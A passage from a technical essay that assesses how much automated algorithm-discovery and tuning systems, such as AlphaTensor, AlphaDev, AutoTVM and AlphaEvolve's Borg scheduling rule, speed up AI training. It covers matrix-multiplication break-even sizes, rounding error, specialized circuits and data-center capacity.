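On an AI chip, the additions also run on slower hardware, because the matrix units can't do a plain block addition efficiently. On an H100, one addition takes as long as 16 multiply-and-add steps, which raises the break-even width to 576.

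Faster schemes replace some block multiplications with extra block additions, and memory traffic makes those additions much slower than their operation count suggests. Multiplying two blocks of width 2,048 takes about 17 billion operations on 13 million numbers, counting the inputs and the result, so a chip can do a lot of arithmetic on each tile it loads before it needs the next one. Adding two blocks takes only one operation for every three numbers moved, so the chip spends nearly all of that time waiting for memory.

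Suppose the chip's peak speed is P FLOP/s, it moves B bytes per second to and from memory, and each number takes b bytes. Saving one block product saves 2m³/P seconds. Each block addition reads two blocks and writes one, so 18 of them take 18 × 3 × b × m²/B seconds. Setting the two equal gives

break-even width = 2m = 54 × b × P/B

NVIDIA rates the V100, a data-center GPU from 2017, at 15.7 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers, with a memory bandwidth of 900 billion bytes per second. That gives a break-even width of about 3,800. The H100 is much faster at arithmetic, but memory bandwidth increased far less, to 3.35 trillion bytes per second. With 16-bit numbers, the H100's break-even width is about 32,000.

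| What the estimate includes | Break-even width for one Strassen step |
|---|---|
| Every addition and multiplication, at equal cost | 15 |
| Multiply-and-add in one step | 36 |
| Slower units for additions (H100) | 576 |
| Memory traffic, 32-bit numbers (V100) | about 3,800 |
| Memory traffic, 16-bit numbers (H100) | about 32,000 |
| Measured in earlier studies of processors and GPUs | 896 to 20,000 |

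The memory estimates are probably too pessimistic for a very good kernel, which can add blocks together while loading tiles it needs anyway. But they suggest that Strassen's method is less attractive on newer AI chips, because arithmetic has sped up more than memory has.

Faster schemes also need extra memory. Each of Strassen's seven products is a quarter of the size of the result, so a program that keeps them all needs 1.75 times the result's memory. Computing the products in a careful order reduces this, but training already uses a lot of memory to store each layer's inputs for the backward pass.

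Large training runs also divide matrices among chips. If eight chips share a parameter matrix of 16,384 columns, each holds 2,048. Strassen's method halves every dimension of the product at each step, so the shortest dimension limits how many steps are worthwhile. Applying the method to the whole matrix would mean adding blocks stored on different chips, and the links between chips are slower than a chip's own memory.

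A fast scheme must also outperform the schoolbook kernels that chip makers have tuned for years, which waste very few operations on large, well-aligned matrices. Strassen's method computes seven block products instead of eight, but this helps only if its kernel runs those seven almost as efficiently. According to a Communications of the ACM report on AlphaTensor, most software for multiplying ordinary, dense matrices doesn't use Strassen-type methods.

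### AlphaTensor's chip-specific algorithms

In AlphaTensor's most practical experiment, Fawzi and colleagues included actual running time in the reward. The task was to multiply matrices of width 8,192 by splitting each into 16 blocks of width 2,048. The chip's standard kernel multiplied the blocks, so AlphaTensor only had to find a way to combine them. The team ran the experiment separately on an NVIDIA V100 with 32-bit numbers and on a Google TPU v2 with bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

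Whenever AlphaTensor completed a correct algorithm, a server with the target chip compiled it and timed it. The supplement by Fawzi and colleagues gives the reward for the whole game as

reward = −(number of multiplications) + 5 × (Strassen's time / the algorithm's time − 0.8)

Strassen's time here is for two levels of his method, which use 49 multiplications. The researchers added the timing term only late in training, after AlphaTensor had learned to find short decompositions.

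The reward gave more weight to the number of multiplications than to speed. Running 4% faster than Strassen's method added only 0.2 to the reward, while one more multiplication subtracted 1 point. An algorithm with 50 multiplications would have had to run about 20% faster to score as well as one with 49, so timing mostly affected the choice among algorithms with the same count.

AlphaTensor can find thousands of different schemes that use 49 multiplications, the same number as Strassen's method. The best ones used more additions than his method but still ran faster because the XLA compiler could fuse those additions into fewer operations.

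Fusion helps by reducing memory traffic. Adding three blocks in two separate steps moves six blocks of data, because each step reads two blocks and writes one. A fused operation moves only four, because it reads the three blocks once and writes the sum. Both versions perform the same number of additions, so counting additions doesn't reveal the difference.

On the V100, AlphaTensor's algorithm was about 8% faster than NVIDIA's standard library and about 4% faster than Strassen's method at a width of 8,192. On the TPU, Fawzi and colleagues report these speedups over the standard method:

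| Matrix width | Strassen, two levels | AlphaTensor, tuned for 8,192 | AlphaTensor, tuned for 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 12,288 | 8.9% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

Each AlphaTensor algorithm outperformed the other at the width it was tuned for, and both kept most of their advantage at other widths. Algorithms tuned for one chip did worse on the other, so a laboratory would probably have to repeat the search for each new generation of chips.

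Strassen's method sped up matrix multiplication on the V100 by only 4.15% to 4.3%, far less than the multiplication count suggests. Replacing 64 block products with 49 would make the matrix multiplication 31% faster if time depended only on the number of multiplications.

The memory estimate accounts for most of the difference. Two levels of Strassen's method need 198 additions of blocks of width 2,048. The first level has 18 additions of blocks twice as wide, equivalent to 72 of these, and the second has 18 in each of the seven products. The additions move about 10 billion bytes, which takes the V100 about 11 milliseconds. The schoolbook product takes about 70 milliseconds at peak speed, and eliminating 15 of its 64 block products saves about 16. The net saving is only 5 milliseconds, a speedup of about 8%. The rest of the difference may come partly from the smaller products running a little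 less efficiently.

The speedups were hard to measure reliably. When the researchers timed a single algorithm repeatedly with ordinary methods, its apparent advantage over Strassen's method ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mostly because the GPU kept changing its clock speed. To correct for this, they timed the two algorithms alternately during the search. For the final V100 results, they fixed the clock speed and took the median of 200 runs.

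The timings also leave out the time spent splitting the matrices into blocks and putting the result back together. The researchers argue that a hand-written GPU kernel could make those steps take almost no time, which is plausible, but someone would have to write it. The researchers also note that hand-written code often outperforms what their automatic compiler produces.

A training run would take about 5.6% less time if every matrix product ran 10.3% faster and these products took 60% of the time, as in the Llama 3 measurement. That would be several times what AlphaEvolve's kernel saved on Gemini, but it applies only if every product is at least 8,192 wide on each chip, and they usually aren't. Alhussein Fawzi, the lead researcher, told Communications of the ACM that the test "isn't the same as embedding these algorithms on real world systems", though he called it a significant proof of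 concept. He added that significant further gains would require searching much larger tensors.

Nobody is known to use AlphaTensor's record-setting algorithms in training. With only its evaluator changed, AlphaTensor found algorithms that ran faster on AI hardware. This is only modest evidence that a restricted system can help AI developers, because these algorithms don't seem to have been used in a training run either.

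### From 49 multiplications to 48

The complex coefficients in AlphaEvolve's original 48-multiplication scheme made it useless for the real numbers in a neural network. Combining real blocks with complex coefficients gives complex blocks, and each product of those takes three real ones, even with the best known trick:

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + ((a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd)i

The three products are ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). In the worst case, this gives 144 real products, the figure Ernest Davis reports, which is more than twice as many as the schoolbook method uses.

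Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers by changing coordinates. For any invertible matrices U, V and W, the product of U⁻¹AV and V⁻¹BW is U⁻¹(AB)W, because V and V⁻¹ cancel. Multiplying by U on the left and W⁻¹ on the right then recovers AB. Each choice of U, V and W therefore turns one scheme into another with the same number of multiplications. They found a choice that makes every coefficient rational.

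Not every scheme that uses complex numbers can be rewritten without them. Igor Kaporin announced a complex scheme with 48 multiplications in 2024, before AlphaEvolve found a similar one, but later work showed that his can't be rewritten this way.

A rational scheme removes the worst problem, but its savings in multiplication must still outweigh its extra additions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives a version that needs 256 additions and 28 multiplications or divisions by 2 or 4 per step. Strassen's method needs 198 additions for the same 4 × 4 split, so the new scheme uses 86 more operations on blocks to save one block product.

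With blocks of width m, the new scheme saves 2m³ − m² operations but adds 86m². By operation count, the schemes break even at m = 43.5, or a matrix width of 174. Memory traffic again makes the break-even width much larger. On a V100, multiplying two blocks of width 2,048 takes about 1.1 milliseconds at peak speed, while the 58 extra additions take about 3.2 milliseconds, not counting the doublings and halvings. By this estimate, the new scheme doesn't overtake Strassen's method until matrices are about 24,000 wide, or about 200,000 wide on an H100 with 16-bit numbers.

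The new scheme compares even worse with Strassen's method when both are applied recursively down to single numbers. Strassen's method takes about 7 × n^2.807 operations and the new scheme about 9.875 × n^2.792, so the new scheme takes fewer operations only for matrices more than about 11 billion wide. Dumas and colleagues describe a version that converts the matrices to other coordinates before the recursion and converts the result back at the end. This lowers the 9.875 to 7, the same constant as in Strassen's original method. But no one would apply either method down to single numbers on a GPU, since the matrix units operate on blocks.

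Even if the additions took no time, switching to the 48-multiplication scheme would save a developer that already used two levels of Strassen's method everywhere only 2% of the time spent on matrix products, or about 1.2% of that spent on the forward and backward passes. A developer that doesn't use Strassen's method has little reason to start with this scheme.

### Rounding errors

Strassen's method can also be less accurate, because it adds and subtracts numbers that cancel exactly in theory but not always on a chip, which rounds results.

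For example, the top-right entry of a 2 × 2 product is a₁b₂ + a₂b₄. Let a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, b₂ = 1.23 and b₄ = 1,000, and round every result to three significant digits. The schoolbook method gives 1.23, which is correct. Strassen's method calculates

a₁(b₂ − b₄) + (a₁ + a₂)b₄

The difference b₂ − b₄ is −998.77, which rounds to −999. Adding 1,000 back gives 1 instead of 1.23, an error of 19%. The correct answer doesn't depend on b₄, but Strassen's method subtracts b₄ and then adds it back, and the rounding in between loses digits of b₂.

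AI training often uses bfloat16 numbers, which have 8 significant bits, or between two and three decimal digits. Matrix units usually add up their products in 32-bit precision, so the schoolbook method loses little accuracy when adding. But Strassen's method has to add blocks before multiplying them, then round the sums to 16 bits to fit the units.

Mathematicians measure this with a growth factor, which says how much each step of a method can enlarge the bound on its rounding error. Dumas and colleagues calculate several versions of it. One version bounds the largest error relative to the overall size of the two input matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). For a 4 × 4 split, their figures imply:

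| Method | Growth in the error bound |
|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 4 |
| 48 multiplications, 2026 version | 25.5 |
| 48 multiplications, 2025 version | 38.2 |
| Strassen, two levels | 46.6 |
| Winograd's variant, two levels | 64 |

The schoolbook figure comes from the standard bound, which grows in proportion to the matrix width. By this measure, the 2026 version is the most accurate fast method known. The researchers found it by changing coordinates again, this time to minimize the growth factor while keeping the coefficients simple. In tests on random matrices, it was almost always more accurate than the other fast methods.

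However, the ranking depends on the measure. Relative to the largest entry of each input, the growth factor is 144 for two levels of Strassen's method, 148 for the 2026 version, and 288 for the 2025 version. By either measure, a fast method can lose more accuracy than the schoolbook method. The bounds suggest that a single step of the best scheme loses about two or three of bfloat16's 8 bits in the worst case. Typical errors are much smaller.

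AlphaTensor's schemes varied widely in numerical accuracy. Fawzi and colleagues report two standard quantities for its 49-multiplication schemes, where lower values mean tighter error bounds. The first ranged from 23 to 39 and the second from 136 to 1,046, compared with 24 and 144 for Strassen's method. One scheme beat Strassen's on both, at 23 and 136, even though AlphaTensor was not rewarded for accuracy. A developer could therefore search for accurate schemes as well as fast ones, but the two goals may conflict, and a search for speed alone could easily choose an inaccurate one.

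Training tolerates a lot of rounding error, so Strassen's method might not damage a model. But a developer would have to check, and an error that slightly worsens training may show up only after a long run. A 4% speedup on large matrix products is a small gain for that risk.

Sums of 8-bit integers may not fit in 8 bits. Signed 8-bit integers only go up to 127, so 100 + 100 needs a ninth bit. Pogue and Nicolici note that each level of Strassen's method adds a bit to the inputs of the multiplications, and Winograd's variant can add two. A chip with multipliers built for exactly 8 bits must split or round these larger numbers.

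### Circuits built for Strassen's method

Specialized hardware can avoid most of these obstacles. Pogue and Nicolici designed matrix units that apply Strassen's method in hardware. Their memory layout lets the circuit read a row from every block at once. The circuit adds these rows together as they enter the multipliers and combines the products as they come out. Because the additions happen at the same time as the multiplications, they need no separate memory accesses and no workspace for intermediate matrices.

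This design uses Strassen's method to reduce the number of multipliers a chip needs, not the number of steps the multiplication takes. One level of the method needs seven small arrays of multipliers instead of eight, and two levels need 49 instead of 64. In tests on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, one level reduced the number of multiplier blocks from 1,024 to 896, and two levels reduced it from 1,152 to 882. The two-level version works at full efficiency on matrices as small as 24 × 24, far below the break-even sizes on GPUs.

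In the two-level design, the extra adders slowed the clock from 388 to 291 MHz, so each multiplier block did slightly less work per second than in the ordinary design. Adding registers, which break long chains of additions into shorter stages, raised the clock to 361 MHz. Each multiplier block then did 22% more work per second than in the ordinary design.

The researchers also put their units into a complete accelerator and reported higher throughput on image-recognition networks than earlier designs on the same family of FPGAs. They tested already trained networks with 8-bit inputs, not training runs. Some of the throughput figures were estimates from a performance model that the team had checked against measurements on a smaller chip.

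It is unclear how well the FPGA results for Strassen's method would carry over to AI training chips. The FPGA's multipliers accept 18- and 19-bit inputs, so they can handle the method's extra bits without added hardware. A chip maker designing multipliers from scratch would have to make them wider to fit those bits. Pogue and Nicolici note that a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of its input width, while an adder's grows only in proportion to the width.

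One level of Strassen's method uses seven block products instead of eight, but three of them multiply two sums and the other four multiply a sum by an unchanged block. Adding two 8-bit numbers can produce a 9-bit result, which needs a larger multiplier. If a multiplier's area is roughly the product of its inputs' bit widths, the multipliers for Strassen's method need 3 × 81 + 4 × 72 = 531 units of area for 8-bit inputs, while eight ordinary multipliers need 8 × 64 = 512. Strassen's method therefore needs a larger circuit even without the adders. For 16-bit integers, the same calculation gives a saving of about 4.5%, but the adders would use up some of it. Training mostly uses floating-point numbers, which need more complicated adders.

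### Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose

Some matrix products have a structure that leaves more room for improvement. Multiplying a matrix X by its transpose Xᵗ (X with its rows and columns swapped) gives a result that is symmetric across the diagonal, so a program has to calculate only half of it. *XXᵗ Can Be Faster* (2025) presents RXTX, an algorithm for this product that uses 5% fewer multiplications and 5% fewer total operations than the best earlier methods.

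As *Multiplying a matrix by its transpose* (2025) explains, the usual recursive method splits the matrix into four blocks and skips one of the two off-diagonal blocks of the result. What remains is four smaller products of a block with its own transpose and two general products. If S is the time for the full product, G is the time for a general product of the same size, and Strassen's method makes half-size products take a seventh of the time, then

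S = 4S/7 + 2G/7

which gives S = 2G/3. RXTX uses a 4 × 4 split instead and lowers the fraction from 2/3 to 26/41, or about 0.634.

Those fractions compare RXTX with Strassen's method for general matrices. With the schoolbook method, half-size products take an eighth of the time, so the same reasoning gives S = G/2, where G is now the time of the slower schoolbook general product. On a chip where Strassen's method is barely faster than the schoolbook method, a well-written schoolbook kernel could therefore be faster than a fully recursive RXTX. Using RXTX for one step and schoolbook kernels for the blocks would avoid some of the loss.

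Multiplying a matrix by its transpose matters less to training than general matrix multiplication does, because the forward and backward passes rarely use it. Some optimizers do use it, such as Shampoo, which multiplies each layer's gradient matrix by its transpose to decide how to update the parameters. A 5% saving on one operation in the optimizer would be hard to notice in a run's total compute, though a mathematical system could find such a saving without any information about optimizers.

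## What older automatic tuning and superoptimization show

Programs with no information about AI have been speeding up the mathematics that AI uses since the 1990s. Their record is the closest thing to a long-term test of the argument from ignorance. It is also relevant to the argument from small gains, because some of these programs have had decades to run out of improvements.

### Timing every version

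An ordinary processor keeps recently used numbers in a cache, a small fast memory, so a good matrix multiplication routine works on blocks that fit there. Suppose the cache holds 32,768 bytes and each number takes 8. Three b × b blocks (two inputs and a result) take 24b² bytes, so they fit if b is at most 36. On a real machine the best block size may be quite different, because it also depends on how early the processor fetches data and how many numbers it can work on at once.

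Clint Whaley and Jack Dongarra presented ATLAS (Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software) in 1998. During installation, it generates many versions of a small matrix multiplication kernel that differ in block size, instruction order, and how far they unroll loops. Unrolling a loop means writing out several repetitions in full to reduce the bookkeeping between them. ATLAS times the versions on the machine instead of predicting their speed, then builds the rest of the library around the fastest.

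FFTW (the "Fastest Fourier Transform in the West") came out of MIT at about the same time. A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and the fast method breaks a large transform into smaller ones. A transform of length 1,024 could become two of length 512 or four of length 256, plus some work to combine them, and each smaller transform can be split further in several ways. These alternatives use similar numbers of operations but access memory in different orders. FFTW times the alternatives for small transforms, reuses the fastest ones when it plans larger transforms, and keeps the fastest overall plan it finds.

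*Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) classes ATLAS and FFTW as black-box optimization, in which the tuner gets information about the hardware only by running programs on it. Neither tool changes the mathematics. Every kernel that ATLAS tries performs the schoolbook multiplications, and FFTW chooses among known ways of splitting a transform. At best, a tuner of this kind brings a routine close to the hardware's peak speed.

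Caffe, a popular deep learning framework of the mid-2010s, used ATLAS as its default library for matrix operations on CPUs. But researchers mostly trained their networks on GPUs with NVIDIA's own libraries, so ATLAS probably contributed little to AI training.

### Searching for the shortest program

A superoptimizer searches for the best equivalent program instead of applying a compiler's fixed rules. Massalin introduced the idea in *Superoptimizer*, a 1987 paper from Columbia University. Massalin's program takes a short piece of machine code and tries every combination of instructions from a chosen set, shortest first, until it finds one that computes the same function.

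The earliest version of Massalin's superoptimizer had to prove that each candidate program always agreed with the original, and it got through only about 40 candidates a second. Massalin replaced the proof with a quick test that runs each candidate on a few inputs chosen to expose wrong answers, which raised the speed to 50,000 a second. Massalin hand-checked the programs that passed and had yet to find an incorrect one.

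One example is the function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A compiler turned it into nine instructions, with comparisons and jumps. The superoptimizer found four that use neither. They rely on the carry flag, a single bit that the processor sets when an addition or subtraction overflows:

1. Add x to itself, which sets the carry flag if x is negative.
2. Subtract a second number y, and the carry, from y. This leaves y at −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise.
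3. Negate the doubled x, which sets the carry flag unless x was zero.
4. Add y to itself, plus the carry. The result is −1, 0 or 1.

Exhaustive search is practical only for short programs, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length. Massalin's superoptimizer took several hours to generate a program of 12 instructions. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, give a formula for the number of possible programs. With four kinds of instruction and four registers (the processor's own storage slots), there are 4 × 4² = 64 possible instructions at each step, and therefore 64¹¹, or nearly 10²⁰, programs of 11 instructions. Checking them all at 50,000 a second would take about 50 million years.

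Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, reported little or no mention of superoptimization in the five years since Massalin's paper.

STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken built at Stanford University in 2013, gave up on trying everything. It makes random edits to a program, such as swapping two instructions or changing one. Each program has a cost that combines how wrong its outputs are on test inputs with how slow it is likely to be. If the cost goes from c to c′, STOKE accepts the edit with probability

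min(1, exp(−β(c′ − c)))

β sets how strictly the search rejects edits that raise the cost. STOKE always accepts an improvement, and with β = 1 it accepts an edit that raises the cost by 2 about 13.5% of the time. Accepting some worse edits lets the search pass through incorrect programs and reach good ones that look very different from the original. Because tests can miss errors, a separate solver then checks that the result gives the same output as the original on every possible input. STOKE's programs matched or beat the output of leading compilers and sometimes code written by experts, but STOKE handled only programs without loops.

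### Tuners aimed at neural networks

According to Chen and colleagues, deep learning software in 2018 relied on libraries that engineers had tuned by hand for a narrow range of chips. Supporting a new chip took a great deal of engineering. Their system, AutoTVM, automated much of that work.

AutoTVM starts from a mathematical description of an operation and searches for a fast schedule, which sets the order of the loops, the tile sizes and the use of the chip's memory. A single GPU operation can have billions of schedules, and compiling and timing one takes a few seconds, so AutoTVM trains a small statistical model to predict which will be fast. It uses the predictions to pick 64 schedules, times them on the chip, and retrains the model on the results.

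The model only has to put candidates in the right order. For two programs with measured times cᵢ and cⱼ and predicted costs fᵢ and fⱼ, the penalty during training is

log(1 + exp(−sign(cᵢ − cⱼ) × (fᵢ − fⱼ)))

If program i is slower, the penalty is about 0.13 when the model scores it 2 units slower and about 2.13 when the model scores it 2 units faster.

With these predictions, AutoTVM found programs that ran about twice as fast as those found by random search. Reusing data from earlier searches made new searches 2 to 10 times faster. AutoTVM ran whole networks 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as existing frameworks did, though the tests didn't cover training. Part of this gain came from fusing neighboring operations into one, which a library with a fixed list of kernels can't always do. On single operations, Chen and colleagues claim only that AutoTVM was competitive with hand-tuned libraries.

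AutoTVM's approach has remained in use. *TVM* (2018) describes a compiler with a built-in schedule search and learned cost model, which makes tuning an ordinary step in preparing a network to run. *TensorIR* (2022) added a search that also decides how to use a chip's specialized matrix instructions. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) uses logs from old tuning runs to train a model that predicts how each scheduling decision changes a program.

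TASO, a 2019 system from Stanford, searched for faster replacements for groups of operations in a network. For example, if a network multiplies matrix A by B and also by C, it can put B and C side by side and multiply A by both at once. Engineers had been writing such replacement rules by hand. TASO generated them from a list of operations and their properties, and an automated theorem prover checked each rule. In 2021, Google researchers described a tuner for XLA, the compiler for its TPUs. It adjusts several stages of compilation together, because a good choice at one stage can make the next one worse.

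Zhihao Jia, who led the work on TASO, also helped build Mirage. *Mirage* (2024) describes the system as the first multi-level superoptimizer for tensor programs. It searches over whole GPU kernels, the blocks of threads inside them, and single threads, so it can build new kernels as well as rearrange existing ones. Amazon, Google, Meta and other companies supported the research.

| System | What it searches | Reported speedup | Compared with |
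|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTVM | Schedules for each operation | 1.2–3.8× | Frameworks with hand-tuned libraries |
| TASO | Equivalent groups of operations | Up to 2.8× | Existing frameworks |
| Google's TPU tuner | Data layouts, fusion, tile sizes and code settings | 5% on average, up to 2.4× | The XLA compiler |
| Mirage | GPU programs at three levels | 1.1–2.9× | Existing optimizers |

The 5% average is the most useful of these figures because it covers about 150 of Google's own models and is measured against a compiler that Google had already optimized heavily. The other figures are ranges or best cases, mostly measured against weaker baselines.

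### AlphaDev

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind announced in June 2023, links these older tools to the newer discovery systems. Justine (2023), a C library author, describes it in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* as deep learning applied to superoptimization. Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev adapts AlphaZero to a single-player game.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a game called AssemblyGame, in which each move adds one assembly instruction to a program. Assembly is the human-readable form of a processor's instructions. After each move, the evaluator runs the program on test lists and compares the output with the sorted answer. The reward combines correctness with speed. Three numbers have only 13 possible orders, counting ties, so the tests can cover every case for lists of three.

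AlphaDev measured speed in one of two ways. If a program has no branches (points where it jumps to different code depending on the data), its length predicts its running time almost perfectly, so the reward penalized extra instructions. Length is a less reliable guide for programs with branches. In one set of programs for sorting up to five numbers, the longer ones tended to be faster. For tasks involving branches, the team timed programs on real machines. Timing is slow, so a neural network estimated the speed of most candidates, and the team timed fewer than 0.002% of them.

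AlphaDev started from an empty program each time. It sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, where the best human version used 18, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46. For four numbers it tied at 28. At one point, the standard method for three numbers computes the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's program computes only the smaller of A and B. This looks like a mistake, but it gives the same result and saves an instruction.

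Sorting three to five numbers matters because programs sort long lists by breaking them into short ones. The AlphaDev team translated its routines into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the LLVM compiler project's C++ standard library. The maintainers accepted them, making the first change to that part of the library in over a decade.

Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for lists of five and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. The detailed timings in their supplement mostly support the first figure. Depending on the chip and the type of number, sorting five elements took 59% to 79% less time. On one Intel chip the time fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds, which makes the new routine about 3.4 times as fast. The results for lists of 262,144 elements are less consistent:

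| Chip | 32-bit integers | 64-bit integers | Floating-point numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | 0.97% less time | 1.27% less | 1.22% more |
| ARMv8 | 1.69% less | 0.48% less | 1.55% less |
| AMD Zen 2 | No clear difference | 2.78% less | 0.80% less |

The headline figure of 1.7% matches the 32-bit result on the ARM chip. The average of the nine results, counting the unclear one as zero, is about 0.9%. The overall gain is much smaller than the gain on short sorts because short sorts are only part of the job (Amdahl's law). On the ARM chip, cutting their time by 61% saved 1.69% overall, so they took up only about 3% of the job.

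Outside researchers soon found that simpler methods could do as well. Mankowitz and colleagues had written that a brute-force search proved no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gave a 14-instruction program with a loop and a 15-instruction program that has no branches but looks up answers in a small table. The proof probably holds only for the limited set of instructions AlphaDev could use. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that was 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's, even though compilers turned it into 18 instructions.

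Ullrich and Hack then attacked the same problem with a classical search that keeps track of how close each partial program is to sorting every possible input. They ran it on a notebook computer and compared it with AlphaDev's published times on TPUs:

| Numbers to sort | Classical search | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 milliseconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | About 17.5 hours |

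They also proved that AlphaDev's program for sorting four numbers is the shortest possible with the instructions available to it. Their search relies on shortcuts designed for sorting, so it wouldn't transfer to another problem. More general methods did badly, and STOKE, for example, failed to find a correct program for even three numbers. In the original AlphaDev study, an adapted version of random search matched AlphaDev on branchless sorting when it started from a nearly optimal program. It seems that expert knowledge of one problem can replace a lot of learning, and that AlphaDev's main advantage was needing less of that knowledge.

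AlphaDev also found a routine for unpacking numbers from Google's data format that ran about three times as fast as the human version. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) also reports a hashing routine (a way of turning data into short codes for quick lookup) that is 30% faster on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. Google released it in Abseil, its open-source C++ library. None of this work involves the matrix arithmetic of a training run, so AlphaDev's direct effect on AI development was probably tiny.

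### How far the precedent reaches

None of these tools set off runaway self-improvement, and the reason is fairly clear. Their results did little to speed up their own searches. ATLAS makes matrix multiplication faster, but its search consists mostly of compiling programs and timing them, so a faster kernel doesn't help it find the next one. AutoTVM does use machine learning, but its model is small, and tests on the chip take up much of the search time. AlphaDev trained on TPUs, where a faster C++ sort would have made almost no difference.

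Their gains also seem to have shrunk as the starting code improved, judging by the results for long lists and Google's models. Some improvement continued because new chips and new kinds of network bring new inefficiencies to remove. Mirage also found large gains years after AutoTVM by searching over more kinds of program. So it's fair to say that gains levelled off for a single routine on a single chip, but not across the field.

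The same record counts against the argument from ignorance, which assumes that a system can't learn enough from its problems or evaluators to help AI developers. ATLAS produced fast matrix multiplication using only run times as feedback. Knowledge about the programs does help, since AutoTVM's predictions beat blind search by a factor of two. But AutoTVM's builders supplied that knowledge as measurements of each program, such as how much memory a loop touches, and the tuner needed no information about what a neural network is for.

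It is harder to say how much these tools advanced AI. Compilers for neural networks now include them, but deep learning took off on libraries that engineers had tuned by hand, and AutoTVM was promoted mainly as a way to avoid this work on new hardware. That makes AI cheaper to run on more kinds of chips, which Pilz and colleagues would call an access effect. It is weaker evidence that autotuning improved the most capable models.

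The older tools are the weakest guide to AlphaEvolve where their record is most reassuring. ATLAS chooses from options that its developers wrote, and Massalin's program and STOKE could handle only short pieces of code. AlphaEvolve has far fewer limits on the code it can change. Its gains on any one problem may level off just as quickly, but the older tools' limits are weak evidence of how large its total gains across many problems will be. AlphaEvolve also runs on Gemini models, whose training it has helped speed up, a feedback loop that ATLAS never had.

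AlphaDev could be applied to new problems, but unlike AlphaEvolve it had to train a network from scratch for each one, which took up to two days. Mankowitz and Michi acknowledged that the method was limited as programs got longer, and they were already exploring searches in C++ instead of assembly.

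## AI that runs data centers as a source of effective compute

Autotuners and superoptimizers speed up individual programs. The operator of a data center can also get more computing from the same building by placing jobs better, losing less work when machines fail, and using less power for cooling. None of this requires changing a model's code, and a system that does it may have no information about neural networks. The result can be the same as buying more chips.

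### How capacity gets stranded

FunSearch worked on a version of bin packing in which each item has one size. Assigning computing jobs to machines is vector bin packing, in which each item has several sizes. A job needs processor cores, memory and perhaps accelerator chips or network bandwidth, and its machine must have enough of each. A machine is full as soon as one resource runs out, and whatever is left of the others is stranded, meaning that no job can use it.

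Suppose two machines each have 64 cores and 256 GB of memory. Four jobs arrive that need 8 cores and 64 GB each, followed by four that need 24 cores and 64 GB each. Together the eight jobs need exactly what the two machines have. A scheduler that always picks the fullest machine with room puts the first four jobs on one machine, which uses up its memory and leaves 32 of its cores unusable. The other machine has enough cores for only two of the larger jobs, so two jobs have to wait while 48 of the 128 cores sit idle. All eight jobs would have fit if the scheduler had put two of each kind on each machine.

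### AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg

The rule that AlphaEvolve found for Borg handles this example correctly because it favors machines where a job would take small and nearly equal shares of the free cores and memory. When the second small job arrives, the empty machine scores −2.88 and the machine that already has a job scores −3.24, so the rule picks the empty one. It then places two small jobs on each machine, which leaves each with cores and memory in the right proportions for two large jobs.

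The search scored candidate rules in a simulator of past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning rule on more recent data that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, and Google installed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed the average recovery of 0.7%.

This is unusually good evidence for a discovery system, because the gain appeared on real machines as well as in a simulator. But Google made all the measurements itself and hasn't published the simulator or how much capacity was stranded before.

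Google had also considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose machines. Novikov and colleagues say the evolved rule performed better, though they give no figures for the comparison. The rule was also easier to understand, debug, predict and install. Engineers can check its four-term formula by hand, as in the example above, whereas a neural network that makes strange choices is hard to fix quickly.

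### How much of the 0.7% is AI hardware

Google hasn't said what kind of capacity was recovered, but the formula considers only processor cores and memory, which suggests that most of it is ordinary computing. Large training jobs usually take whole machines, so fitting small jobs together more efficiently does little for them. The recovered cores can't train a large language model at a useful speed.

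However, AI development does use ordinary processors to prepare training data, run the tests that score a model's code, and run many of the evaluators that discovery systems depend on. If the rule stops small jobs from using up the memory of machines that have accelerators, it might also free some of those accelerators.

Suppose, hypothetically, that AI uses a quarter of Google's fleet. If the recovered capacity is split in proportion to current use, AI gets 0.7% more compute. If Google gives all of it to AI, AI gets 2.8% more. If the recovered capacity is all cores and memory and AI is short only of accelerators, AI gets almost nothing. With algorithms improving by 3× a year, a 0.7% gain is worth about 2.3 days of progress, and a 2.8% gain is worth about nine.

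### Evolved policies for AI clusters

Other systems search for policies specifically for AI hardware. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveys those that use language models and distinguishes between results obtained in simulators, on real clusters and in production. Among the systems that schedule or place AI work, only AlphaEvolve has a reported production deployment.

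| System | What it decides | Where its developers measured it | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Which machine gets a job | Google's whole fleet | 0.7% of resources recovered |
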